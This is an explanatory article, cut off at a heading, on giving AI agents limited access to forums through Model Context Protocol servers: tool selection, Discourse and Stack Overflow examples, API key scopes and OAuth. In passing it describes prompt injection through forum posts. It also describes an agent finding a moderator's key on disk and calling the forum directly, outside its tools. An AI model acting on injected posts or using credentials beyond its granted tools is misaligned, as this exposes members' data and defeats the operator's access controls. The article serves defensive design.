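# Giving AI agents limited access to community platforms through Model Context Protocol servers: permissions, rate limits and risks

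## How an MCP server connects an AI agent to a community platform

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for how AI applications discover and use outside tools and data sources. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that supports the protocol. Forums, question-and-answer sites and code-hosting communities now use MCP to let AI agents search and read what their members have written, and sometimes to let them post. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions for a user, such as searching a forum for an error message, opening the two most promising threads and drafting a reply.

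Giving an agent limited access means deciding which actions it may take, on whose behalf and how often. A platform's operator can build many of these decisions into a single program, the MCP server. How reliably the server can enforce them depends on where it runs and what it can observe.

### Host, client and server

The host is the application in which the user types. *Architecture overview*, the Model Context Protocol's introductory guide, lists Claude Desktop and the code editor Visual Studio Code as examples. The host keeps the conversation, passes it to the language model and asks the user for consent. For each server the user connects, the host creates a separate MCP client, which sends requests only to that server. The MCP server offers the platform's content and functions to agents. Someone who has connected a forum, a calendar and a folder of files is running one host with three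 clients, each connected to its own server.

The protocol's maintainers deliberately gave the host most of the coordinating work. They want servers to be easy to build, and the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) says that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This protects the user's privacy, but it also means that the forum's server receives a search query without the request that led to it. The forum therefore cannot tell whether the user asked for the search or the agent got the idea from a web page it had just read.

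Servers can offer tools, resources and prompts. A tool is a named function that the agent can call, with a description and a defined input. A resource is data that the host application can attach to the conversation, and a prompt is a reusable request template that the user picks. The official MCP server for the forum software Discourse has examples of the first two. Its documentation, reproduced in the server directory Glama's *Discourse MCP*, lists `discourse_search` as a tool and the list of all the forum's tags, with usage counts, as a resource. A prompt could be a template that asks for a summary of everything new in a thread since last week.

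Tools deserve the most attention from anyone setting limits. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes them as "model-controlled", meaning that the language model can find and call them based on the conversation, without the user naming them.

### One search, step by step

From here on, the example is an invented home repair forum with 50,000 members and one million posts. Most of its categories are public, but one is open only to staff, who use it to discuss complaints and bans. Members can also send each other private messages. The operator runs an MCP server for the forum. A member whose boiler loses pressure every night asks an AI assistant whether anyone on the forum has fixed this.

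The client first sends a `tools/list` request to find out what the server offers. The server returns the name, description and input format of each tool. The host combines these with the tools from every other connected server in one registry, and the language model uses the descriptions in it to choose which tools to call. A server may tailor its list to the permissions that come with the request, for instance by leaving out the posting tool for a caller with read-only access.

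The model now has the boiler question and the tool descriptions in its context, the text it works from. It outputs the name of a tool and the arguments to send. The host intercepts this output before anything leaves the user's machine, which gives a person the chance to step in. Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call and that applications ask for confirmation. These recommendations are for the makers of hosts, and the forum's operator cannot enforce them. The operator should not assume that anyone looked at the call before it arrived.

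The client then sends the call. To a server on the internet, in the format of the protocol's revision of July 28, 2026, it looks like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: search_topics

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_topics",
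    "arguments": {
      "query": "boiler loses pressure overnight",
      "max_results": 5
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "HomeHelper",
        "version": "3.2"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"
    }
  }
}
```

The lines above the gap are headers, which identify the type of message for web infrastructure. The message itself is below the gap, written in JSON-RPC, a widely used convention for calling a function on another computer. The `id` lets the client match the response to its request. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires `_meta` to include the protocol version and the client's capabilities. The client's name is optional and unverified, and the *Overview* advises against relying on it for security decisions. If the forum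 required a login, another header would carry an access token, the credential that shows what the sender may do.

(Developers should copy the format from the specification. The sample request with which Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the revision lacks both compulsory fields, and a server that follows the rules must reject it.)

When the server receives the call, it checks the arguments and sends a request to the forum's own interface. In an older version of Discourse's search tool, which Glama's *discourse_search* reproduces, the server adds a search prefix if someone has configured one, sends the query to the forum's ordinary search address, and trims the results to ten unless the caller asked for another number. The forum runs the search with the calling account's permissions, so the server needs no search engine or copy of the million posts.

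A search with the current Discourse tool returns the number, title and short address name of each matching topic, but none of the posts. To read those, the model has to call `discourse_read_topic`, which by default returns five posts with their authors, dates and full text. The boiler question therefore takes at least two calls, and an agent that opens four threads and reads further in one of them makes six, including the search. An operator who plans to cap calls should count how many a typical question needs before setting the limit.

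The host adds each result to the conversation, and the model reads it and either answers the user or calls another tool. If a search fails because of a badly formed date, for example, the server returns an explanation marked as an error, which the client should pass to the model so that the model can correct the call and try again.

At this point, the model's context contains text written by strangers alongside the user's question. This text is untrusted content, meaning that neither the user nor the platform vouches for its authors. Prompt injection is an attack in which text that an agent reads as data makes it follow the attacker's instructions. Anyone who can post on a forum can attempt it, because the language model receives the post and the user's request as one stream of text. A later section covers how these attacks work and how often they succeed.

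### Local programs and remote services

The boiler search went to a server that the forum's operator runs. The server Discourse announced in October 2025 is instead a program that each user runs on their own computer. The host's client launches it in the background, and the two exchange single lines of JSON through the program's standard input and output. The Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) defines this arrangement. A local server usually serves one client.

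Discourse first planned to build its MCP server into the forum software, but made it a standalone program instead. In *Discourse MCP is here!*, Falco, a Discourse engineer, explains that the plan changed because the field was moving fast and a standalone program could connect to every existing Discourse forum at once. The program translates the interface that Discourse already has for other software into MCP, so the restrictions on that interface's keys still apply, as do its rate limits, which cap how many calls may arrive in a short period.

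Any user can point an MCP server at a forum without the operator installing it, configuring it or knowing about it, and the server needs no login to read public content. Falco presents it as an advantage that nobody has to "bother your friendly Discourse admin" before trying this, but for an administrator it is a warning. The server has its own safety settings, and writing is off by default, but the person who runs the server controls those settings. A user could change them or write a different program for the same interface, so only the limits that the forum itself enforces apply to everyone.

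Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, runs its MCP server itself. Users add the server's address to their AI application, log in with their Stack Exchange account and accept the terms, according to the documentation on the directory page *Stack Overflow*. Stack Overflow (2025) announced the server in December 2025 as a beta version with a cap of 100 requests a day. Anthropic's connector catalogue entry, *Stack Overflow*, lists three tools: `so_search`, `get_content` and `answers`. A remote server like this costs the platform money to run, but it lets the operator choose the tools, see every call made through the server and withdraw a tool from all users at once. If the platform also has a public interface for software, a local program can still use that instead.

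The two arrangements sometimes overlap. Discourse's program can also accept web requests, though only from the machine it runs on. To connect it to ChatGPT, Falco tells readers to start it in that mode and then expose it to the internet with tunnelling software. This gives a public address to a program meant for one person, which may hold that person's key to the forum. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), which defines the remote connection, recommends that local servers accept connections only from their own machine and that all servers authenticate whoever connects. A tunnel bypasses the first precaution, so a server exposed this way needs authentication.

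### What the July 2026 revision changed

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP began as a way for a single AI application to talk to a program on the same computer. The protocol kept some features of that design, including sessions. Under the previous revision, from November 2025, a client opened with an `initialize` request that stated its version, capabilities and name. The server answered with a session ID, which the client had to include in every later request. Model Context Protocol (2026), presenting the release candidate in May, pointed out that a session tied the client to the copy of the server that issued the ID. A platform running several copies therefore had to route each client back to the right one and keep a shared record of sessions.

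The July revision removed the opening exchange and the session number, the first changes listed in the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. Every request now includes the information the server needs to process it, as the boiler search does, so any copy of the server can handle it. A client can send a separate `server/discover` request to learn a server's abilities in advance. If one call has to build on another, the server issues an identifier, for example for a half-written draft, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. The server should check on every such call that the caller may use that draft, because a caller can know the identifier without having permission.

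The revision also made clients repeat the method and the tool's name in the headers `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`. This may be the most useful change for a community platform, because a gateway in front of the server can now count searches, or block every call to a posting tool, without reading the message body. Servers must reject a request whose headers and body don't match, so a client can't get a post through by labelling it as a search. The change doesn't help with local programs, because their messages have no headers.

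Operators who limited calls per session will have to limit them by the account or token behind each request instead. They cannot rely on the client's name, because a client can send any name.

When a server needs an answer from the user in the middle of a call, such as whether to publish a reply, it returns a result marked `input_required`, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. A forum could require this confirmation before every post, but the answer comes through the client, and the server has no independent evidence that a person gave it.

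Old and new formats will coexist for a while. The official software kits for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# supported the revision the day it was released, but the web mode in version 0.3.1 of the Discourse program still issues session numbers and accepts one client at a time.

### Users, operators and members

The member with the boiler wants a quick answer and would be glad for the agent to read everything that might help. The operator pays for the computing, is responsible for what appears on the site and may sell additional access. Stack Overflow's documentation, for example, refers people who need more than 100 calls a day to the company's sales department. The members whose posts the agent reads were writing for each other, and they may one day get a reply that an agent wrote.

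These interests conflict soonest over private messages. Suppose the boiler's owner asks the agent to search the inbox for a tip that a plumber on the forum once sent. The owner can agree to the search, but the plumber, who wrote only to the owner, has no say in whether the message now goes to an AI company's model. The staff-only category raises the same problem on a larger scale, because a moderator's agent that reads it copies complaints about named members into a conversation stored outside the forum.

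MCP gives the user and the operator each a program that can act for them. The host asks for the user's consent, and the server applies the operator's rules. The protocol requires servers to check inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean outputs, but only recommends that clients ask for confirmation and keep a log. The forum's members have no program acting for them and see no consent screen. Their interests are protected only as far as the operator writes them into the server and the forum's rules. The operator must do this knowing that a few of the 50,000 members may be writing posts to hijack other people's agents.

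## Choosing which content and tools to expose

An operator protects the forum's members mainly by leaving content and tools out of the MCP server. The options range from public threads, where a mistake does little harm, to the site's settings, where one call can affect every visitor. An operator who only wants agents to answer questions about boilers can expose the lower-risk options and leave out the rest.

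### From public threads to the admin panel

Anyone with a browser can already read the home repair forum's public thread about boilers that lose pressure overnight, so an agent that reads it reveals nothing new. People write staff topics and private messages for a smaller audience. The safe starting point is to give the server access only to what an anonymous visitor can see, even when the caller has logged in. The operator can still require a login to count calls.

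The amount an agent reads also matters, because a program that reads page after page can build a competing copy of the forum or a profile of one member, while a search returns only the few threads relevant to a question. Discourse's `discourse_list_user_posts` tool returns up to 50 of a member's posts per call. Even if each post is public, a member's collected posts on a home repair forum could reveal which street they live on, when they are away and which window doesn't lock.

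Discourse tells agents that visit Discourse Meta, the company's own forum, to fetch only the pages a user's request needs and not to download in bulk. But a program can be written to ignore this, and leaving out an export tool won't prevent bulk copying either. `discourse_read_topic` returns at most 50 posts per call, so copying the home repair forum's million posts would take at least 20,000 calls, which a script could easily make unless something caps them.

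A mistake in reading discloses information, but moderators have to find and remove anything an agent writes by mistake. Write tools can therefore wait until the read tools have run for a while without trouble.

Administrative functions should be on a separate server, if they are exposed at all. Discourse's program can edit themes, which control the look of a forum, and Glama's copy of the documentation includes a warning that theme code can run for every visitor. Some of the administrative tools have safeguards. The tool for site settings changes one ordinary setting per call, requires the caller to state the current value, and reads the setting again afterwards. The tool that acts on the moderation queue requires the argument `confirm: true`. But the language model fills in the arguments, so requiring confirmation this way catches mistakes but doesn't prove that a person agreed.

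### The Discourse catalogue

Discourse says version 0.3 of its program has 131 tools, up from 25 in the previous version. The jump is a little surprising, because a developer had said in the discussion under Falco's launch announcement that the team did not want the number of tools to explode. The compromise is toolsets, which are groups of tools that the operator (whoever starts the program) can switch on or off together.

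Someone who names no toolsets gets the default tools for searching, looking up members, and reading topics, posts, chat and drafts. Tools for moderation, themes, webhooks (automatic messages to other systems), site settings and configuring Discourse's own AI features are opt-in. The tools that list categories and groups are also opt-in, although they seem harmless by comparison.

The default catalogue also includes private messages. Anonymous users can't read these without logging in, but a member who supplies a personal key to get better search results also lets the agent read their inbox. An administrator's key can expose even more, since Discourse lets some accounts read other people's private messages.

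A more cautious user could start the program like this:

```sh
npx -y @discourse/mcp@latest \
  --site https://forum.example.com \
  --toolsets search,topics \
  --tools_mode discourse_api_only
```

The `--site` setting ties the program to one forum and removes the `discourse_select_site` tool. That tool would otherwise let the model move to any other Discourse forum on the internet, using a stored key if the user has one for that site. The `--toolsets` line drops private messages, chat and drafts. The last line stops the program from requesting additional tools from the forum, which it does by default.

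E-mail addresses stay hidden unless someone sets `--show_emails` and the program has administrator access. A member in the launch discussion wanted the addresses to ask questions about customers, and a developer replied that only an administrator's key could allow that. The setting covers only the e-mail field in the user tools, so the agent can still read an address that a member typed into a post.

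Limiting the program to certain categories is harder. When a member asked how to do it in the same discussion, the reply was to tell the model to add a category filter to its searches, which works only if the model does so every time. The documentation now describes a `--default-search` option that adds a fixed prefix to every search query. This is more reliable, but it applies only to searches. An agent can still find a topic number in a link inside another post and use `discourse_read_topic` to read that topic, even if it is in another category.

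### Why a hidden tool is not a forbidden action

Discourse warns in its documentation that toolsets are "not an authorization or complete capability boundary". They filter only the built-in tools, so the program's resources remain available whatever the user selects. With a login, those resources include the user's drafts and a list of chat channels with direct messages. The program may also add tools that it discovers on the forum, unless the user turns this off as described above.

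The main reason is that leaving out a tool doesn't limit what the key can access. Suppose a moderator of the home repair forum starts the program with the `search` and `topics` toolsets and a moderator's key. The model has no tool for the moderation queue, but the key still gives access to it. If the agent can also run commands on the moderator's computer, it could find the key in a settings file and send a request straight to the forum, which would accept it.

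In the reverse case, an ordinary member can switch on every toolset without harm. The model will see the moderation tools and may try one, but Discourse checks the member's permissions when the call arrives and refuses it, as it would for any program using the same key. Hiding the tools only makes the model less likely to try them.

Hiding a tool is still worthwhile, because a model that isn't shown a deletion tool won't delete a thread by misunderstanding a request. But a client can send a call with a hidden tool's name, so an operator who runs a remote server also needs to make the server reject that call. An "access denied" reply for a topic in the home repair forum's staff category would confirm that a topic with that number exists. The forum should instead reply that the page does not exist, as Discourse does when someone without staff rights asks for its internal records on groups of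 tags.

### Choosing single tools

A toolset can include tools that an agent doesn't need. The `topics` toolset in the command above contains the tool for reading a thread, which is needed for the boiler question, but also one that lists everything a member has posted. GitHub had the same problem with its MCP server and in December 2025 let users select individual tools. In GitHub's example, someone who uses one tool to read files and another to read proposed code changes would otherwise have to load two toolsets with 27 tools in total.

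GitHub's reason was mostly to save space in the model's context, since each loaded tool's description takes up room that the conversation could use. Loading three to ten of the most popular tools cut context use by roughly 60 to 90 percent compared with loading all the default toolsets. GitHub links heavier context use to higher costs, slower responses and worse performance, but the figure measures only the space saved, not any change in attacks or mistakes.

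Saving context space may be becoming a weaker reason to limit tools. Discourse points out that newer clients such as Codex and Claude Code can handle very large catalogues by choosing which tools to load into the context, and concludes that users can safely select every toolset and let the agent choose. The program's own documentation advises selecting everything only when someone deliberately needs every function. That is better advice, because the model can still call all 131 tools even if the client loads them only when they seem useful.

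Users of GitHub's remote server can choose which tools to expose by adding an `X-MCP-Tools` header to their client's settings. They can also delete the header, so it restricts only those who want the restriction. Many people don't use such settings. About 17 percent of users enable the server's read-only mode, according to a March post by Model Context Protocol (2026) on how servers label their tools. Some of the others do need to write. Even so, a forum operator should offer a small set of tools by default and ask people to request more.

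### A small server, or none

Stack Overflow went furthest in this direction. Its documentation on the directory page *Stack Overflow* describes two tools. `so_search` searches for words in questions, and `get_content` fetches a question, answer or comment by its number. Neither of them can post, vote or list a member's activity. Anthropic's catalogue also lists a third tool, `answers`, which the documentation doesn't describe. Anyone can read the same answers on the website, but the compulsory login lets the company count each account's calls.

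This design seems the best model for the home repair forum. It covers the boiler question completely, and the operator can explain it to members in two sentences. However, it leaves out some useful features, such as browsing new questions in a category. Stack Overflow says it wants feedback to decide whether the beta is worth further investment, so the design could still be expanded or dropped.

LessWrong, a discussion site devoted to rationality, gives agents a way to read without any MCP server. LessWrong offers most of its pages in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links, as well as in the usual HTML. An agent asks for the Markdown version with a header or by adding `?format=markdown` to the address. Separate addresses return the latest posts, search results, a post's comments or a member's page, and lists stop at 100 entries. An agent can leave out bulky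 media, mathematics and tables by adding `?compact=1`. The instructions ask for no key for reading. (They also explain how an agent can help with a draft, but for that the author has to share a link with a key in it.)

Any agent that can fetch a web page can use this approach, and the operator has no second program to maintain. Agents also get only what any visitor could read. But the operator gives up the tool list and login that MCP would provide, so it can't give one member's agent less access than another's, and it has to enforce usage limits with weaker evidence of who is calling. This is a reasonable trade-off for a site that wants its essays read as widely as possible, but a riskier one for a forum full of photographs of members' houses.

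### Reddit closes the anonymous route

Withholding a tool achieves little if the same posts remain public on the website, because many AI applications can read web pages by themselves. Reddit, one of the largest discussion sites, spent 2026 restricting this kind of access, and shut down the addresses that returned its pages as data without a login. In a statement quoted on the developers' site tech-for-dev, Reddit said it did this because people could use those addresses to scrape the site "without accountability".

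A Reddit employee then announced that everyone would have to log in to use Old Reddit, an older and lighter version of the site. The employee's statement, reproduced in Slashdot's *Reddit Will Require You To Log In To Use Old Reddit*, called the logged-out pages "a significant source of abusive scraping". In August, Bell (2026) reported in *Old Reddit could be the next casualty of Reddit's war* that the company also planned to retire its public API, the interface for outside programs.

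Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, quotes the timetable that Reddit administrators posted for restricting access. Support for RSS feeds, which let other software follow new posts, was to end on November 13, 2026. On January 12, 2027, Reddit will start removing API access from apps that have not registered or contacted it, and the remaining public access will end in March. Developers can move their apps to a platform that Reddit controls. Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026) reports that the company planned to require a login for all browsing by the end of October.

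A login requirement would shut out people who read without an account, such as somebody who finds the boiler thread through a search engine. Members may not gain much either. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, cited both scraping and the advertising business as motives, and Heer objects that the company isn't acting out of respect for its users' contributions and won't pay for them. MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) reports that companies with data agreements will keep their access.

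A forum with 50,000 members has less to sell and depends more on visitors who arrive from search engines. Its operator can keep public threads open to browsers and require a login only for the MCP server. This won't stop a determined scraper, but it gives well-behaved agents a way to access the forum that lets the operator measure their use.

### Labels that a client cannot rely on

An operator can attach annotations to each tool, which tell the host what sort of action to expect. The protocol has had them since March 2025. Apart from a display title, there are four, and each has a cautious default for tools whose authors leave it out:

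| Annotation | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, beyond adding to what is there | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | true |

A host might run a tool labeled read-only without asking the user and show a warning before running one labeled destructive. But the server's author writes these labels, which MCP calls annotations, so a dishonest author could mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes the user's files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a label that it could not trust. In response, the protocol defined every annotation as a hint and required clients to distrust hints from any server they have no other reason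 to trust.

Model Context Protocol therefore recommends relying on network controls and sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed-off part of the computer, for real guarantees. In practice, most clients trust a server once the user has chosen to install it. The protocol's contributors have proposed more annotations, such as one for tools that return sensitive data, but these would have the same weakness.

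Even accurate labels leave some risks unaddressed. The forum's `search_topics` tool is read-only, so a host may run it without asking for approval, yet it brings strangers' text into the conversation. Its `openWorldHint` should stay true even though it reaches only one database, because anyone can register and post there. Under the protocol's guidance, a tool that posts replies should have `destructiveHint` set to false because it only adds content, but a wrong reply about gas pipes could do more harm than a deleted one. Labels on individual tools also can't describe the risk of combining them. A tool that reads private messages is far more dangerous in a session that also has a tool for sending text elsewhere.

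The operator of the home repair forum should label its tools accurately all the same, because good hosts will use the information.

### What members have agreed to

Under Discourse's *Updated Terms of Service Template*, the default terms that come with the forum software, members own what they write, including public posts. They give the company that runs the forum permission to copy, publish and analyze their posts, and to provide them "to other users of the forum". This permission plausibly covers an agent working for a logged-in member. It less clearly covers the AI company that runs the model, or an anonymous caller who has never seen the terms. An operator who plans to offer an MCP server should settle in writing whether these uses are allowed.

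Stack Overflow has a clearer basis, because its members' contributions carry a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA. Anyone can reuse a text if they credit its author and release any adapted version under the same terms. The company promises that its MCP server always returns attribution to Stack Overflow with the content. This is sensible, but naming the site alone doesn't satisfy the licence, which requires credit for the person who wrote the answer. The server also can't make the model repeat the credit in its reply to the user. The home repair forum's server should return the author's name, the date and a link with every post. It therefore can't remove usernames to protect privacy, since that would also remove the credit that such a licence requires.

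Deleting a post may not remove every copy of it. Suppose a member posts a photograph of a broken front-door lock with a description of the house, then deletes the post the next day. Under the default terms, the company's permission to use the post ends when the last copy is gone from its own backups, caches and other systems. Any agent that read the description in the meantime has left a copy in a conversation that the operator can't reach. If the member also gave the post a Creative Commons licence, other people may lawfully continue to share it. The terms also exclude the company's liability for recipients who break the member's licence, so the member would have to pursue them alone.

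The operator can at least limit the number of copies. A server that searches the live forum, as Discourse's does, stops returning a post soon after it is deleted, but a downloaded archive still contains it. This is a stronger reason to refuse bulk export than the load on the forum's computers. If the operator builds a separate search index for agents, the operator also has to remove deleted posts from it.

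The default terms also include the rule "You may not automate access to the forum", which many operators have probably forgotten. The ban covers every program except web browsers and public search engines. In the discussion under Falco's announcement, a member pointed out that the terms of Discourse Meta forbade using the new server there.

Discourse last updated Meta's terms on March 25, 2026, five months after the MCP server came out, and they still contain the ban. Yet in its instructions to agents, Discourse calls the server the preferred way to access Meta and also tells them to respect the site's terms. An agent that followed these instructions strictly could not use the server. Netlify, a web-hosting company, has almost the same ban in the terms of its support forum, and it explicitly mentions bots.

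This contradiction may never lead to a lawsuit, but it makes the rules hard to enforce fairly. If the home repair forum's terms ban all automation but the forum allows it through the server, a member whose agent downloads too much can reasonably ask why this use broke the rules and others didn't. Before switching the server on, the operator should replace the clause with one that permits automated access through the server, within its limits, and forbids bulk copying by any route. A forum that uses Discourse's default terms has promised to e-mail members about substantial changes, and members must accept the new terms to continue, so they will learn about the agents before the agents arrive, as they should.

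### A catalogue for the home repair forum

The table applies these choices to a public, remote server for the example forum. "Restricted" means the tool exists but returns less than the forum's software could provide, or works only for some callers.

| Tool | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `search_topics` | Exposed | It answers most questions and covers only public categories |
| `read_topic` | Exposed | The agent needs the posts themselves; each comes with author, date and link |
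| `list_categories` | Exposed | It helps the agent narrow a search; the staff category does not appear |
| `list_new_topics` | Restricted | Recent topics only, because endless paging would amount to bulk export |
| `get_member` | Restricted | Username and public role, to show who is a moderator; no e-mail address or biography |
| `list_member_posts` | Withheld | Collected posts can reveal where someone lives and when they are away |
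| `export_posts` | Withheld | Deleted posts would survive in every downloaded archive |
| `read_private_messages` | Withheld | The other correspondent has not agreed; the owner can paste in the one message that matters |
| `read_staff_topics` | Withheld | Complaints about named members would end up in conversations outside the forum |
| `save_draft` | Restricted | Off at launch; later for logged-in members, who publish the text themselves |
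| `create_reply` | Restricted | Off at launch; later for a small group of members under separate rules |
| `review_queue` | Withheld | Moderators who want help with it need a separate server and separate keys |
| `change_settings`, `edit_theme` | Withheld | One bad call could affect every visitor, and no member's question requires it |

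## Deciding whose authority the agent uses

The same tool can return different results depending on the account behind the call. When an anonymous visitor's agent requests a topic in the home repair forum's staff category, it gets a message that the page does not exist. A moderator's agent making the same call with the moderator's key gets every complaint in the topic. After choosing the tools, the operator therefore has to decide whose authority the agent has when it uses them.

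The agent can act as an anonymous visitor, on behalf of one member, through its own bot account, or as an administrator. The table shows what each option would mean if the home repair forum ran on Discourse.

| Identity | Credential | What the agent can read | What it can write | Name on its posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous visitor | None | Public threads | Nothing | None |
| Delegate of one member | User API key | Whatever that member can read, including their private messages | Whatever the member may write, if the key allows writing | The member's |
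| Bot account | Single-user key from an administrator | Whatever the bot's account can read, within the key's limits | Whatever the bot's account may write, within the key's limits | The bot's |
| Administrator | All-users key with global scope | Everything, including any member's private messages | Everything, including site settings | Any member's |

### What each Discourse key can reach

The boiler question needs no key, but if agents call anonymously, the operator can't suspend one that misbehaves without affecting others.

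A member who wants the agent to do more can give it a User API key. Discourse's *User API keys specification* explains how a program obtains one without a moderator's help. The program sends the forum its name, a public encryption key and a list of scopes, which are named permissions such as `read` and `write`. The forum shows the member these permissions and, if the member approves, encrypts the new key so that only the program can read it. On recent versions of Discourse, the member only has to open a web page and type a short code such as ABCD-2345, according to the documentation on Glama. The member's profile shows when the program last used the key and has a button to revoke it.

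These scopes are coarse. Discourse's built-in list has a single `read` scope that covers both public threads and the inbox. The list also includes `one_time_password`, which lets a program log in to the site as the member. An agent doesn't need this scope, and a member who approves it by accident grants much more than read access.

The operator can limit this access in the forum's settings. One setting controls which scopes any User API key may have, and another controls which groups may create keys. By default the groups include trust level 0, the level of a new account, so almost everyone can connect an agent. If the operator removes `write` from the permitted scopes, members can't create keys that let an agent post, whichever MCP program they run. The change would also affect phone apps that post with such keys.

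To set up a bot account, an administrator creates an ordinary forum account, perhaps named RepairBot, and a key that works only for that account. Discourse's *Create and configure an API key* lists three kinds of scope for the key: global, read-only, and granular, which limits the key to selected actions and sometimes to selected parts of the site. Scopes can only restrict the account's existing rights, so the operator should first give RepairBot the rights of a new member. The operator should also keep checking those rights, because if a moderator later adds RepairBot to the staff group to get help with complaints, everyone who can use the bot may get access to the staff category.

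An administrator can also create a key for all users. A program with this key chooses whose authority to use by putting a username in the `Api-Username` header of each request. A read-only version of the key is still unsafe because the program can name any member and read whatever that member can read. It could go through members' inboxes and the moderators' complaints without changing anything on the site.

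Discourse added scopes to limit the damage someone could do with a stolen key. Keys that already existed became global keys, and Discourse's *Use scoped API Keys* tells administrators who want limits to revoke them and create new ones. The operator of an old forum should check for these global keys before connecting anything to an AI model.

People can easily give an agent more authority than it needs. The MCP program's documentation uses `system`, Discourse's built-in administrator account, in its examples of administrator keys. In the discussion under Falco's announcement, a member who couldn't get the write tools to appear switched to `system`, generated a new key and reported that everything worked. An ordinary User API key would have been enough for posting, and it would have kept the posts under the member's own name, since only a global key can post as somebody else.

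The home repair forum's server reads with a visitor's permissions, no matter who has logged in. Moderators should likewise leave their keys out of any session that doesn't involve moderation.

### From a refused request to an access token

Discourse's keys work for people who set up a program by hand. A remote MCP server also needs a way to let in AI applications that its operator has never heard of. For this, the protocol uses OAuth 2.1, a version of the standard that lets people authorize one online service to act for them at another without sharing a password. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the authorization relationships can cross several systems and organizations. On the home repair forum, they involve at least the member, the company behind the AI application and the forum.

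OAuth also adds an authorization server, the program that logs members in and issues access tokens. It can run alongside the MCP server or be operated by someone else. Discourse's procedure for User API keys resembles OAuth but has its own rules, so the home repair forum would need an authorization server that recognizes forum accounts.

Suppose the forum requires a login and the member's AI application, HomeHelper, sends the boiler search without a token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* includes an example of the refusal, which would look like this for a forum:

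```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata="https://mcp.forum.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
                         scope="posts:read"
```

The code 401 means the request needs a valid token. The address leads to a small public file that identifies the forum's authorization server, and `posts:read` is the scope that a search requires. HomeHelper fetches the file, then requests a description of the authorization server's login pages and the features it supports. Nobody has to enter these addresses by hand.

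HomeHelper now needs a client ID so that the authorization server can identify it. If the forum's operator has registered HomeHelper in advance, it already has one. Otherwise, the preferred method is to use a web address as the ID. HomeHelper's maker publishes a file at that address with the application's name and its redirect addresses, which are where the forum may send login results. An older method, dynamic client registration, lets any program register itself on the spot. The July 2026 revision keeps it only for compatibility with older systems.

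A published file shows that HomeHelper's maker controls a web domain, but it can't show which program on the member's computer will receive the result. Many AI applications run on the user's machine and use a `localhost` redirect address, which points to a port on that machine. A malicious program there can present HomeHelper's file and listen on a port of its own. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore calls for the consent page to display the redirect address and warn about local ones. It also lets operators decide which domains to trust. The home repair forum could let any application read but allow only a short list of approved ones to post.

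HomeHelper opens the forum's login page in the member's browser. The member logs in and approves HomeHelper's request to read posts. The authorization server then sends the browser back to HomeHelper with a short-lived code, which HomeHelper exchanges for the access token.

Two checks protect this exchange. In the first, called PKCE, HomeHelper creates a random secret before opening the browser and sends only a scrambled version of it. It must later present the original secret along with the code, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it. In the second, HomeHelper records which authorization server it is dealing with and compares this with the identity in the reply, if the reply includes one. Without this check, a malicious server could trick HomeHelper into handing over a code issued by a legitimate server. The July 2026 revision, which "hardened" authorization according to Anthropic's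 *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), requires clients to make this comparison.

HomeHelper must also name the forum's MCP server in a field called `resource`, both when it requests the code and when it requests the token. The authorization server can then issue a token that works only on that server. If HomeHelper later sends the token to a gardening forum's server, that server has to reject it.

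HomeHelper repeats the search with the token in the `Authorization` header and gets its results. It must include the token in every later request too, and the server must check each time that the token is still valid and meant for this server. The July revision removed sessions, so the server can't rely on an earlier login.

### Asking for permission to post

A few weeks later, the forum has opened `create_reply` to a small group of members. The boiler's owner is one of them and asks HomeHelper to thank the person whose advice worked. HomeHelper's token only covers reading, so the server refuses:

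```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="posts:write",
                         resource_metadata="https://mcp.forum.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
                         error_description="Posting a reply requires write permission"
```

The code 403 means the server has accepted the token, but the token doesn't permit this action. HomeHelper should send the member back to the authorization server to approve the additional scope, a process called step-up authorization. It should request `posts:read` and `posts:write` together, because a new token with only `posts:write` might not let it search. It should then retry the call and give up after a few failures.

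Requesting write access only when an agent tries to post spares most members from ever granting it. If someone steals the token of a member who only searches, the thief can't post with it. The operator also gets a record of which applications asked for more access and when. But a server that hides `create_reply` from callers with read-only tokens, as the protocol allows, will never receive the call that triggers the request for write access. The operator therefore has to show the tool to members who are eligible to post but haven't yet granted write access.

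The server's public file should list only the scopes a basic search needs. If the server's first refusal doesn't specify a scope, the client asks for every scope in that file. If an operator lists `posts:read`, `posts:write` and `moderation` there, every member may see a consent page asking for all three.

For each call, the server has to check the token, its scope and the member's current rights on the forum, because a scope records only what the member has allowed the application to do. If moderators suspended a member yesterday, a token issued last week with `posts:write` may still be valid, and a server that checks only the scope will publish the agent's reply. Model Context Protocol lists relying on the scope alone among the common mistakes.

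### Servers without a login

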